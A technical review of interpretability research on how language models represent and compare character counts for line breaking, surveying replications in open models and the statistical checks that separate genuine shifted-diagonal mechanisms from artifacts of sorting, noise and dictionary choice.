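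In the second experiment, they used the aluminum prompt. They subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for each of many other counts in turn. They changed the last two tokens together, keeping them 6 characters apart, in three neighbouring layers. Changing only the six main directions was enough to alter the prediction, so the model very likely reads the count from the curve. However, every substituted vector is an average the model could encounter in ordinary text, and a model with a lookup table would respond the same way.

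The experiments on characters remaining come closer to testing the shift because they act on the boundary heads' output. They show that later layers use the distance to the end of the line, but they don't show how the heads calculated it.

The "@@" experiment tests how the model gets its lengths, which happens before it compares them. In git diffs, which record changes to code, a line can begin with "@@" and some numbers, and it makes sense to start counting characters after them. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one have learned to attend to this marker as well. When "@@" was inserted into the aluminum prompt, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break. In a further test of 180 character pairs, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that greatly disrupted the prediction mostly resembled code or delimiters. Pairs that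 distracted the heads more also tended to change the prediction more. These results are good evidence about how the model gets its lengths, but they don't show how it compares them, because an error in a length would upset any method of comparison.

The evidence for the shift itself consists mainly of the matrices with their controls, the heads' attention on real text and the successful prediction of further heads. A more direct experiment would raise the count and the width together, for instance from 42 and 50 to 72 and 80. If only the difference matters, the boundary heads should attend as before. Another experiment would remove one boundary head at a time, which should make the model worse at the distances where that head's output changes most. Haiku's weights are not public, so most researchers can't run these experiments on it, and projects such as *Chasing the Counting Manifold in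 Open LLMs* look for the representation in open-weight models.

### Arithmetic without a band

Haiku makes a second comparison, without a shifted diagonal, between the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word to determine whether the word fits. About 90% of the way through the model, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A matrix of inner products between them would be close to zero everywhere, so sorting it would not reveal a diagonal.

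The model can still compare the two lengths because the same vector contains both. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part that grows with the remaining length r along one direction and a part that grows with the word's length w along a second direction. A latent whose input direction is the second minus the first receives w − r, and it becomes active when the word is too long. A flat boundary separates the cases where the line should break from those where it shouldn't. Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text using only three dimensions, and it scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They also found latents that are active only when the likely next word doesn't fit, and others that are active when it barely fits.

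The count is the sum of the lengths of the tokens on the line, but the heads that compute it don't use a shifted diagonal to add each token's length either. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer attends only to the previous newline and favours counts of 5 to 20. Later in the line, it attends to recent tokens and favours a count of about 40, adjusted down if those tokens are short and up if they are long. Other heads do something similar over different stretches of the line. Each makes a rough estimate along almost a single direction, and together they form the curve. Five such heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers.

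Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a shifted diagonal for one step of line-break detection and other methods for the steps before and after it. A search for shifted diagonals alone would find the boundary heads but miss the addition that produces their input and the comparison that uses their output.

### The complexity tax

If both families contained ten latents, each boundary head would have 100 connections between them, and three heads would have 300. The geometric description needs two curves and one offset for each head. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden of describing the connections individually a "complexity tax". In their view, the latents accurately describe what the model does, but split it into so many pieces that a reader misses the structure and has to understand each connection separately.

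The argument for the geometric account depends on what it explains, because a shorter description isn't automatically closer to how a network works. The account predicted that one boundary head would not be enough, and it explains why the matrix has extra bands and why the same head works at many widths.

The saving also came only after much work with latents. The researchers had failed to find the right quantities with probes, and even after finding dozens of latents related to newlines, they could not distinguish them until they tested the latents on text with known widths. They could then easily label every token with its character count. Such labelling would be much harder for a variable that nobody can measure or name in advance, and the researchers relied on latents alone for the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum". They describe the result as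 an existence proof rather than a general recipe, and call for methods that can find such curves automatically.

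## Searches for the same shift in open models

The best way to check Gurnee and colleagues' account of Haiku is to look for the same parts in models anyone can inspect. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) searched across the widest range of quantities: bracket nesting depth (0 to 10), Python indentation (0 to 5 levels), the row and column of a table cell, and the size of a number as a power of ten (0 to 8). They used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B.

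For each value of a quantity, they averaged the model's activations and examined how these averages were arranged. For brackets and table columns, more than 90 per cent of the variance lay along a single direction in the middle and later layers. They describe this as replicating Haiku's curve, but that curve bends through about six directions, while these averages form a nearly straight line. Positions on a line don't produce a band, so the quantities with the simplest geometry are poor candidates for one.

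It is doubtful that bracket depths even lie along a line. In Gemma-2-2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, while the one for depth 0 points in a different direction, so depth 0 alone may account for most of the variance. On new text, probes predicted the correct depth only 53 to 57 per cent of the time. The same opening bracket can occur at any depth, which counts against Bassi and Tomar's suggestion that the geometry is simple because a bracket's token reveals its depth.

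The search also covered latents in the two Gemma models. For brackets, 15 of the top 20 latents in one layer of Gemma-2-2B responded mainly to particular depths. For indentation and table rows, the latents mostly picked out the value 0, which isn't tiling. No dictionary was available for Qwen3-4B, the model whose heads rearranged the averages most.

### What the twist score measures

To measure that rearrangement, Bassi and Tomar multiplied the averages by a head's query weights and compared the distances between them before and after. The twist score is

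1 − corr(distances before, distances after).

It is zero if the weights keep all the distances in proportion. These are the highest scores of any head in each model:

| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table row | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
| Size of number | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

The study uses the arrangement before the head acts as its baseline. It includes no comparison with a random head or random map, so it is hard to tell how large a score must be to be meaningful. Qwen's scores for indentation and number size are 2.4 to 3.8 times Gemma's, rather than the 4 to 10 times given in the text. Qwen also has 1,152 heads, while Gemma-2-2B has 208, which makes a high maximum score more likely for Qwen, although its average head scores higher too.

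A head can get a high twist score by discarding most of the information about a variable. Suppose six indentation levels are evenly spaced on a line, and a head distinguishes only between indented and unindented code. It puts level 0 at one point and levels 1 to 5 at another. The distances between levels before and after this change have a correlation of 0.38, so the twist score is 0.62, almost twice the highest score of any Gemma head. But this head can't produce a shifted diagonal, because it treats levels 1 to 5 alike.

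By contrast, the 60° rotation in the example with 12 latents shifts the band but leaves every distance unchanged, so its twist score is zero. The score is therefore nearly useless for finding shifts produced by rotations.

Bassi and Tomar's analysis also leaves out the keys. They passed a single set of averages through the query weights, so they had no second set to match it with and no connection matrix. If a head turned the query curve and the key curve by 60° each, the band would be back on the main diagonal.

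A separate ordinality score partly addresses the problem of discarded values. It is the absolute rank correlation between the true values and their positions along the main direction after the query weights are applied. Qwen's high-twist heads for indentation scored at least 0.77, and those for number size scored at most 0.23. Bassi and Tomar conclude that the indentation heads rearrange the values while keeping their order, as Haiku's heads do, and that the number heads scramble them.

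The contrast is suggestive, but with only six indentation levels, a random order would reach 0.77 about one time in ten. Several heads reached that value, but this is weaker evidence than it might seem because they take similar averages as input. Ordered queries also don't establish an offset on their own, since an offset is defined only relative to a set of keys.

### Replacing the main directions

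Bassi and Tomar then tested whether the main directions contain the information about each quantity. They replaced the part of a token's activation in the top three directions with the same part from a token with a different value, and checked whether a probe could still read the original value. For indentation in Qwen3-4B, the probe's accuracy fell by 52 percentage points from 90 per cent, while replacing three random directions changed it by 0.1 points. Across brackets, indentation and tables in all three models, accuracy fell by 26 to 83 points, compared with at most 1 point for random directions.

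These gaps are large, but the control is easy to beat because three random directions out of more than 2,000 contain very little information. A probe trained to distinguish the values should also fail when someone swaps the directions in which the values differ most.

The result was less clear for numbers. For number size in Qwen3-4B, replacing the main directions lowered the probe's R² by 22.2, while replacing random directions lowered it by 3.1. The ratio is about 7, but the paper reports a ratio above 28 for every case.

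In the abstract on the conference website, Bassi and Tomar wrote that this patching "causally confirms" that the subspaces carry task-relevant information. In the full paper, they claimed only that the information is concentrated there, because they did not test whether the model's output changed.

### A curve that forms during training

Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer from scratch to predict line breaks in synthetic text with one fixed width. The model abruptly began to predict the breaks accurately at the same time as the curve of character counts emerged. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training. As the curve approached its final shape, removing the subspace raised the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict a line break.

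During the transition, the updates to the attention weights had low rank, so a few directions accounted for most of the change. The loss also briefly had a direction of negative curvature, along which it falls faster the further the weights move. Chaudhari interprets both as signs of escape from a saddle, a region where the loss is nearly flat until the weights move in a direction that lowers it. Starting with smaller weights delayed the transition. Low-rank updates are more consistent with one shared map than with a separate entry for each count, but learning a simple threshold could also produce them.

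This model may need only a threshold. If no line can exceed 80 characters, for example, the model can store that limit in its weights and only has to detect when the count gets close. Because the width is fixed, the model doesn't have to compare two varying quantities as Haiku does, so this experiment can't reproduce the shift.

### The curve and its latents in larger models

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* has the same limitation, because it uses a width of 150 characters throughout. It measures line-break predictions and representations in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but does not test any heads.

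Larger models were not always better at predicting line breaks. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent of them, while GPT-2 XL, nearly four times as large, predicted only 19.7 per cent. In Llama3.1-8B, three directions captured 97.1 per cent of the variance in the average activations at different character counts, and these averages formed a smooth, ordered curve. The curve in GPT-2 small was less coherent.

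The open models resemble Haiku most closely in their latents. In Llama3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the 20 latents that varied most with the character count had preferred values spread over nearly the whole line. Some, such as a Llama latent that peaks near 62 characters, had hill-shaped tuning curves. The output directions of the selected latents were enough to rebuild most of the curve that represents the count.

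The researchers also measured how far each curve turned in the plane of its two main directions. The average was 1.94° per character in Llama3.1-8B and 1.76° in Gemma-2-9B, or roughly three-quarters of a turn over the line. This is weak evidence that the models use a rotation, because GPT-2 small averaged 1.82° even though only 58 per cent of its steps went in the same direction. The main directions of many smooth curves follow waves that fit the length of the range, whatever produced the curve. Repeating the measurement with lines of 80 and 300 characters would help separate the two explanations. A rotation built into the model should keep the same angle per character, while the angle from an artifact of the analysis would shrink as the line got longer.

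An earlier page, HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), announces a partial reproduction in Llama 3.1 8B but gives no measurements and no tests of heads. It comes from the Hugging Face account of one of the same two researchers, so it shouldn't count as a separate replication.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) reports a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B and tests whether the model uses it. Removing the curve's three main directions at layer 5 greatly increased the error in the position of line breaks at every width tested. Removing three random directions had little or no effect. This is much better evidence of a causal role than a drop in a probe's accuracy, because the error is measured in the model's output.

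Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of additional weights to move the activations towards an ideal helix, without training on line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error was still 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes outside the helix's three directions. These experiments concern the helix rather than the attention heads that read it.

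### Heads that count down

The closest match to Haiku's boundary heads comes from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how this model writes a sentence with a requested number of words. Gurnee and Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study, so this is a test on a new model but not by an independent group.

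They found three heads in layer 18 that read the requested length. Head 28 is most active early in the sentence, head 24 becomes active around the middle, and head 30 peaks at the end. The plot gives positions as fractions of the sentence, so it doesn't show whether these points fall a fixed number of words from the end or a fixed proportion of the way through. Two words before the end is 80 per cent of the way through a 10-word sentence but 90 per cent of the way through a 20-word one. Only a fixed number of words would correspond to a constant shift.

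To build the matrix, Dunefsky and colleagues used prompts that each contained several random strings of equal length, from 5 to 49 characters. They took the heads' key activations at the closing mark of the second string and their query activations at each position in the third. After subtracting the averages, they computed the cosine similarity between the query for every position and the key for every length. For heads 24 and 30, the highest values lay approximately on the main diagonal. For head 28, they lay slightly to one side, so a position matched a somewhat longer string. The matrices also had faint extra bands from ringing.

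Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that both models use the same geometry. The aligned curves and the ringing support this, but the evidence for a shift is weaker. Two of the three bands are centred. Heads 24 and 30 have bands in nearly the same place but are active at different points in a sentence, so offsets don't fully explain when each head is active. The study also lacks two controls from the Haiku paper, which repeated the comparison without the head's weights and with a random head.

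They tested the stored length causally by copying activations at the closing marks from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters into prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50. The model then usually ended the next string at about the shorter length. This is strong evidence that the model reads a target length from the closing marks, but they did not remove the three heads to see whether this reading depends on them.

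### Parts reproduced so far

Of the four main parts of the Haiku account, open models have the curve and the latents, and there is partial evidence for the other two:

| Part | Reproduced? | Best evidence in open models |
|---|---|---|
| Counting curve | Yes | Several model families |
| Latents that tile it | Yes | Llama3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B |
| Heads that shift one curve against another | Partly | Aligned curves in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with a slight offset in one head |
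| Causal role | For the curve, not the heads | Removing the curve in Llama-3.1-8B and in a small transformer |

None of these studies computes a matrix of character counts against line widths through an open model's heads and compares it with the same matrix computed without them. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model to try this on, because researchers have already found the curve and the latents there and shown that the model uses the curve.

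## False patterns and the tests that catch them

The matrix for Llama-3.1-8B could contain a clean band even if none of the model's heads shifts a count. The easiest way to produce a false band by mistake is to sort the latents by their connections.

### Sorting noise into a diagonal

In a matrix of random numbers with 12 senders and 12 receivers, every receiver has a strongest sender by chance. If the researcher lists the receivers in the order of their strongest senders, the receivers' largest entries form a staircase from one corner to the other. These entries also stand out, because in normally distributed noise the largest of 12 entries averages 1.6 standard deviations above zero, while the other 11 average slightly below zero. With 12 receivers the staircase has gaps, because about four senders are not the strongest for any receiver, but with several hundred receivers it follows the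 diagonal closely.

The same sorting hides a real shift. In a rotation by 60°, the sender at 0° connects most strongly to the receiver at 60°, so that receiver goes to the top of the list, level with the 0° sender. The other receivers also move up two places, which puts the band on the main diagonal, and the researcher would conclude that the network copies the heading.

Statisticians call this mistake circular analysis, or double dipping, because the same data are used first to define the groups and then to test them. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a group of neurons that shows no overall change after a manipulation. The researchers then split the neurons by how active they were before the manipulation, and the quiet ones seem to have become more active. But some of those neurons were quiet only by chance, and their activity would have risen on a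 second measurement even without the manipulation.

Neuroscientists also face this problem when they record many neurons during a task and sort them by when each fires most. The resulting plot looks much like a connection matrix, with a diagonal that suggests a sequence. *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory* notes that sorting may produce sequences even in random data, and reports that the diagonal did not appear after shuffling. For *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum*, researchers recorded from rats during delays of 1, 5 and 10 seconds. When they shifted each neuron's spikes by a random time, the sequences in the 1-second and 5-second trials disappeared, and the order of the peaks in the 10-second trials no longer predicted the order in the 5-second trials.

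Another check is to compute the order from one part of the data and look for the pattern in the rest. In *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, the researchers computed the order for one mouse from 500 seconds of a recording and saw the same sequences outside that stretch.

The researcher should order latents by their tuning curves. If the matrix contains virtual weights, this is enough to avoid circular sorting, because the weights don't depend on the text used to measure the tuning. Attribution edges come from activations, so the researcher should measure tuning and edges on different sets of prompts. Dropping a latent because its tuning curve has two peaks is reasonable, but dropping it because its row doesn't fit the diagonal band selects for the pattern being tested.

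### Bands from smooth curves

A correctly sorted matrix can still contain a band that the network doesn't use. The problem is worst for the plain circle that Michaud and colleagues studied. If the senders and the receivers each tile a circle in a plane, the map M between the planes is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d). Any such matrix is the sum of two simpler ones:

- rows (p, −q) and (q, p), where p = (a + d)/2 and q = (c − b)/2
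- rows (r, s) and (s, −r), where r = (a − d)/2 and s = (b + c)/2

The first turns the plane by some angle α and stretches it by A = √(p² + q²). The second reflects the plane and stretches it by B = √(r² + s²). The connection from a sender that prefers θ to a receiver that prefers φ is then

W = A cos(φ − θ − α) + B cos(φ + θ − β),

where β depends on the direction of the reflection. The first term depends only on the difference between the two headings, so it gives a shifted diagonal with offset α. The second depends only on their sum, so it gives a band that crosses the main diagonal. Every connection matrix between two circles consists of these two patterns.

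The squares of the two terms average A²/2 and B²/2 over all pairs of headings, so the rotation's share of the squared strength is A²/(A² + B²).

If a, b, c and d are independent random numbers from one normal distribution with mean zero, then p, q, r and s are also independent and normal, with equal variances. A² and B² are each a sum of two squares of such numbers, so both follow the same exponential distribution. Because they are also independent, the share of A² in their sum is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Half of all random maps are therefore more rotation than reflection, and one in ten has a rotation share above 90 per cent.

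A share of 90 per cent, with A = 0.95 and B = 0.32, looks very convincing because the strongest receiver is never more than 20° from its place on the shifted diagonal, less than the 30° between neighbours in a family of 12. The band's strength varies by a factor of two along its length, but this is easy to miss in a coloured plot. Adding latents doesn't help, because the 576 entries from 24 senders and 24 receivers still come from the same four random numbers.

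Curves with more frequencies are much safer. If each curve contains k frequencies of equal strength, it occupies 2k dimensions, and M consists of k² blocks of size 2 × 2. Each block connects one of the sender's frequencies to one of the receiver's. Only the k blocks that connect a frequency to itself can contribute to a shift-only pattern, and on average only half of their squared strength is rotation. The mean shift-only share is therefore ½ × k/k² = 1/(2k). (The share follows a beta distribution with parameters k and 2k² − k, which gives the last column below.)

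| Frequencies | Dimensions | Mean shift-only share | Random maps with a share above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 in 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/6 | About 1 in 850 |

Even the shift-only part of a random map rarely amounts to one clear shift, because each frequency turns by its own random angle. A true shift by 60° turns the first frequency by 60°, the second by 120° and the third by 180°. If a random map turns the first by 60°, the second and third have a 1 in 144 chance of both landing within 15° of the required angles. Researchers could easily report these angles along with the offset.

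Haiku's curves have about six dimensions, so a random map is an unlikely explanation for the boundary heads. But the frequencies in a real curve don't have equal strength. If three frequencies account for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the variance of both curves, the shift-only part's expected share of the total strength is 23 per cent, up from 17 per cent when the frequencies are equal. The more one frequency dominates, the closer this share gets to its value for a plain circle.

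### What to compare a band with

Shuffling the receivers' preferred values to see whether a band survives tests only whether the order of the receivers matters. Between two smooth curves it nearly always does, because neighbouring latents have similar directions. For 12 senders and 12 receivers on circles, a shuffled matrix has on average one eleventh of its squared strength in the shift-only part, and fewer than one shuffle in 100,000 reaches 90 per cent. A 90 per cent share would therefore count as overwhelming evidence under this test, even though one random map in ten produces it.

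Motor cortex researchers have dealt with a similar problem. When they plot the activity of many neurons in a few dimensions, it often seems to rotate, and they need to know whether any smooth, correlated activity would do the same. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, which is about a different brain area, explains why ordinary shuffles can't answer this. Shuffling time points keeps the number of dimensions but destroys the smoothness, while shuffling task conditions does the opposite.

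*Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* uses a stricter method, developed by Elsayed and Cunningham. It generates artificial recordings that match the real one in their averages and in their correlations across time, neurons and conditions. A rotation counts as a finding only if it is stronger in the real recording than in the artificial ones. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* uses 1,000 such artificial recordings. Rotations that had been significant were no longer significant when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle or movement signals. So a small family of latents may fail a strict test even if its pattern is real.

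For a connection matrix, the equivalent is to keep both families unchanged and replace only M with random numbers. This follows the general advice of Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, to test a proposed discovery against models that already contain the established facts, which here are that both curves are smooth and have few dimensions. Rubinov estimates that circular reasoning has affected more than 3,000 studies in network neuroscience over a decade.

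Other heads from the same model are usually a better comparison than a random matrix. A trained head may read some directions of the residual stream much more strongly than others, and other trained heads are more like it in this respect. The comparison should include many heads, because a head that is no different from the rest will still beat one randomly chosen head half the time, but will beat all of 19 only one time in 20. The Haiku study used a single random head, so its comparison is weak evidence on its own.

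The comparison also has to account for the number of heads searched. If each of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads were a random map between two circles, about 115 would have a rotation share above 90 per cent. A researcher who picks the best head from the whole model should compare it with the best of 1,152 random maps.

### One curve in two layers

A diagonal between latents in different layers may show only that a curve has persisted in the residual stream, where whatever a layer writes stays until a later layer removes it. If an early layer writes a curve that represents heading, sparse autoencoders at layers 5 and 10 can both tile it. The connection matrix between their latents then has a clean main diagonal, even if the layers in between do nothing with the heading.

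Ameisen and colleagues found chains of this kind when they trained a separate transcoder for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path passed through seven latents, all for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder replaced them with latents in the first layer. On average, it shortened paths between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But for the same prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph doesn't show that Copenhagen latents activated a latent for Denmark, or that the two kinds then reinforced each other in later layers.

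The identity-map control from the Haiku study tests whether a component adds anything. Another useful test is to remove the output of the layers in between and check whether the receivers still respond. If they do, the diagonal reflects what was already in the residual stream.

A curve that only persists normally gives an offset of zero, but inconsistent sorting can create a nonzero one. Suppose a latent responds to character counts from 35 to 55, with its peak at 42 and the midpoint of its range at 45. If the researcher sorts one family of latents by peaks and the other by midpoints, the band moves by three characters even though the curve has not changed.

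### Latents that are never active together

Virtual weights have the further problem of interference. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this with two kinds of co-activation weighting. Let a_j be the sender's activation, a_i the receiver's, and E an average over many passages of text. The first corrected weight is

W_ij × E[a_j, counted only where a_i > 0].

It gives the sender's average contribution while the receiver is active, so a pair that is never active together gets zero. The second,

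W_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_i],

counts text more heavily when the receiver is strongly active, because latents often respond weakly to several unrelated things. For a latent that makes the model name a game, many of the largest original weights were hard to interpret, and the second correction brought more sensible ones to the top.

In ordered families, this correction can create a band by itself. Suppose every weight between 12 senders and 12 receivers is 0.1, so the weights contain no pattern, and the network rotates headings by 60° along some other route. Each latent has an activation of 1 at its preferred heading and 0.5 at the two neighbouring ones. The factor E[a_i a_j] / E[a_i] is then 0.75 for latents exactly 60° apart, 0.5 one step from that offset, 0.125 two steps from it and zero beyond that. Multiplying it by the weight of 0.1 gives corrected weights of 0.075, 0.05, 0.0125 and 0,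 which form a clean band with an offset of 60°. Plotting the factor separately would show that it produces the whole band.

Co-activation weighting also removes inhibitory connections. If one latent reliably keeps another inactive, the two are never active together, so both corrections give their connection a weight of zero. Bands of negative weights beside the positive ones were an important part of the mechanism in the heading network and between the hue detectors, and much of this pattern could disappear in a corrected matrix.

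Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied interference in a network where they knew which weights were real. They trained it to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, so the real weights form the main diagonal and all the others are interference. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

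In a harder version, the network had to imitate a more complicated set of connections with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Many interference weights were as large as real ones, so discarding small weights could not separate the two kinds. In another variant, the features were split into two groups that never occurred together. Weights between the groups varied more than weights within a group, and some were very large and negative. The researchers describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results shown at a lab meeting.

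*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* confirms the main problem in a trained transformer. The researchers measured how helpful each weight was by removing it and recording how much the model's loss rose, and they found helpful and harmful weights at every size. Looking at a single route can also mislead. One latent that responds to newlines got its largest positive inputs from the token's position in the text, but position also reached it through attention, and the two contributions almost cancelled. A band along one route could likewise disappear when researchers add up all the routes.

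Interference between two ordered families can look like a shifted diagonal. Suppose a model represents weekdays on one circle and compass headings on another, and never uses them together. The planes containing the circles still overlap slightly in the residual stream. This overlap acts like a random 2 × 2 map, so half the time the sorted matrix will have something like a shifted diagonal. This false pattern can be recognized by its weakness. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/64, far below what a useful connection between matched directions would give.

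### When the latents change

Training a second dictionary on the same model usually gives different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how much this changes the connections. Li trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M from several random starts, computed the connections between the layers, and tried to rebuild one run's connections from another's.

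The score is the share of the connections' squared strength that the rebuilt version reproduces. Matching each latent with at most one latent from the other run gave a score of 0.22, while describing each as a combination of a few latents from that run gave 0.57. Only a fifth of the latents' output directions could be described by a single latent from the other run.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that one reason for such instability is that many different tilings can cover the same curve equally well. One dictionary might place its latents at 0°, 30° and 60°, and another at 15°, 45° and 75°. The latent at 15° has no exact match in the first dictionary, but the sum of the latents at 0° and 30° points in the same direction. Li did not examine ordered families, so the study doesn't show how much of the mismatch comes from different tilings.

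Individual connections change between two such tilings, but the offset in degrees should not, so a researcher can train several dictionaries and compare the offsets. If they agree, the band doesn't depend on one dictionary. It could still come from a random map, because the model's weights, and therefore M, are the same each time. To test that, the researcher needs a second model trained from different initial weights, as in the toy network. Two random maps between circles would have offsets within 15° of each other only one time in 12.

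Graphs that contain only active latents are even less stable. Li's autoencoders keep the 32 latents with the highest scores at each position and set the others to zero. Li rebuilt the connections among one run's active latents from the latents of the other run. The score was 0.85 with all of the other run's latents, but 0.47 with only its active ones. Most of the loss came from latents that had narrowly missed the cutoff. Restoring the tenth of the inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11 per cent. A gap in a band built from attribution edges may therefore appear only because a latent ranked 33rd instead of 32nd.

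Researchers then usually prune the graph to make it readable. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the default pruning left 55 nodes, while much lighter pruning left 236. Pruning a sorted matrix can change which mechanism it appears to show. In the rotation by 60°, the connections fall from 1 on the band to 0.87 and 0.5 beside it. Removing everything below 0.9 leaves 12 entries of 1, which is the lookup table for "add two". This raises the rank from 2 to 12, so rank is meaningful only for the unpruned matrix.

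### What rank can show

Noise gives every measured matrix full rank, so researchers look at the singular values, which measure the strength of the matrix's independent patterns. The rotation by 60° has two singular values of 6 and ten of zero, while the lookup table has 12 of 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds singular values of up to about 2. The rotation's two patterns still stand out, but the lookup table's 12 cannot be told apart from the noise, even though its band is easy to see in the plot. Failing to find many strong patterns is therefore not evidence for a low rank. Averaging along the diagonals works better for the lookup table, because the average of 12 entries has much less noise than one entry.

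If two strong patterns account for nearly the whole matrix, the network can't be using an independent connection of equal strength for each value. But any map between two circles would give such a matrix. For curves with more dimensions, the angles by which the separate frequencies turn are better evidence. A high rank rules out the rotation of a single plane, but the sharpening of hues showed that it doesn't rule out a shared rule.

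### Held-out and in-between values

If one map serves all values, a researcher should be able to learn it from some of them and predict the rest. There are two ways to do this, and they test different things. The researcher can fit a complete linear map from the senders' directions to the directions they produce, or fit only the offset:

| Prediction for headings left out of the fit | Rotation | Lookup table for "add two" | Random map between circles |
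|---|---|---|---|
| From a complete linear map | Correct | Fails | Correct |
| From the offset alone | Correct | Correct | Usually wrong |

Only the rotation passes both the complete-map test and the offset-only test. The lookup table fails the complete-map test because each sender's direction is perpendicular to the others and so gives no information about them. It passes the offset-only test because its stored answers all follow the same rule. A random map passes the complete-map test because any two headings that aren't opposite determine what a linear map does to the whole plane.

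The choice of headings also matters. A linear map always sends opposite inputs to opposite outputs, so on a plain circle an offset measured near 0° must also hold near 180°, even if the map is random. Headings near 90° and 270° provide a real test, because errors from the map's reflection part have the opposite sign there from those near 0° and 180°.

These tests leave values out of the researcher's fit, but the network saw all of them in training. Success on cases left out of training is much stronger evidence against a stored list. For example, small transformers trained to compare only neighbouring items could also order distant ones. It is hard to be sure that a large language model's training text didn't contain a particular pair.

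Another possible test uses values between the ones the latents prefer. Bhalla and colleagues moved the activations of Llama3.1-8B gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This shows that the representation affects the output, but a network with two stored answers could also shift smoothly from one to the other. Temperature is a better variable for this test because it has a meaningful middle value. Halfway between cold and hot, the model should output "mild" rather than split its probability between the two extremes.

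Abrupt steps between values would be evidence against a continuous map, as they were for weekdays. The researcher should measure the model's own activations or output, because dictionaries like Li's can make a smooth change in the model look like a series of steps. In these dictionaries, a latent that passes the cutoff jumps from zero to almost the cutoff's value. In the public dictionaries Li tested, when zeroing one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change.

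### Changing the offset

The most informative experiment would edit the connections so that they apply a different shift. Turning the sender's activations by 30° isn't enough, because a lookup table would also give the correct output for the new heading. Most interventions on language models so far have edited activations rather than connections, including those that replaced character counts in Haiku and altered sums in Llama-3.1-8B.

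In the example with 12 latents, the researcher would choose six headings and find a linear edit that moves each of their directions one place round the circle without changing anything perpendicular to them. Applying this edit just before M should increase the shift from 60° to 90°. If M is a rotation of the plane, the shift increases for all 12 headings, because the six chosen ones span the plane. If M is a lookup table, the shift increases only for the six chosen headings and stays at 60° for the other six.

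The same experiment would work on a boundary head in an open model. The researcher would take perhaps 20 character counts spread along the line, use them to fit an edit that moves the count curve forward by three characters, and apply it only to the query side of that head. For counts not used in the fit, and at every line width, the head's attention should then peak three characters earlier. The predicted probability of a line break should also change most at the distances where this head matters. An edit of the same size in random directions should have little effect.

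A test should edit the model itself rather than a dictionary's version of it. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of changes in their replacement model resembled those in the real one after one layer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but that the differences grew considerably over later layers. Changing one latent at a time is also risky because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, it can push the activations off the curve, where the model's response is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary values.

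If the shift changes by the predicted amount for values outside the fit, and the model's answers change with it, the network very likely uses one shared map at that point, though it may also have other routes to the answer. If only the fitted values change, the connections work more like separate entries. If nothing changes, the researcher may have edited the wrong directions, or the model may not depend on the component. Removing the component, as Cueva and colleagues did with the shifters' connections, would help distinguish these two explanations, although another component could still take over its role.
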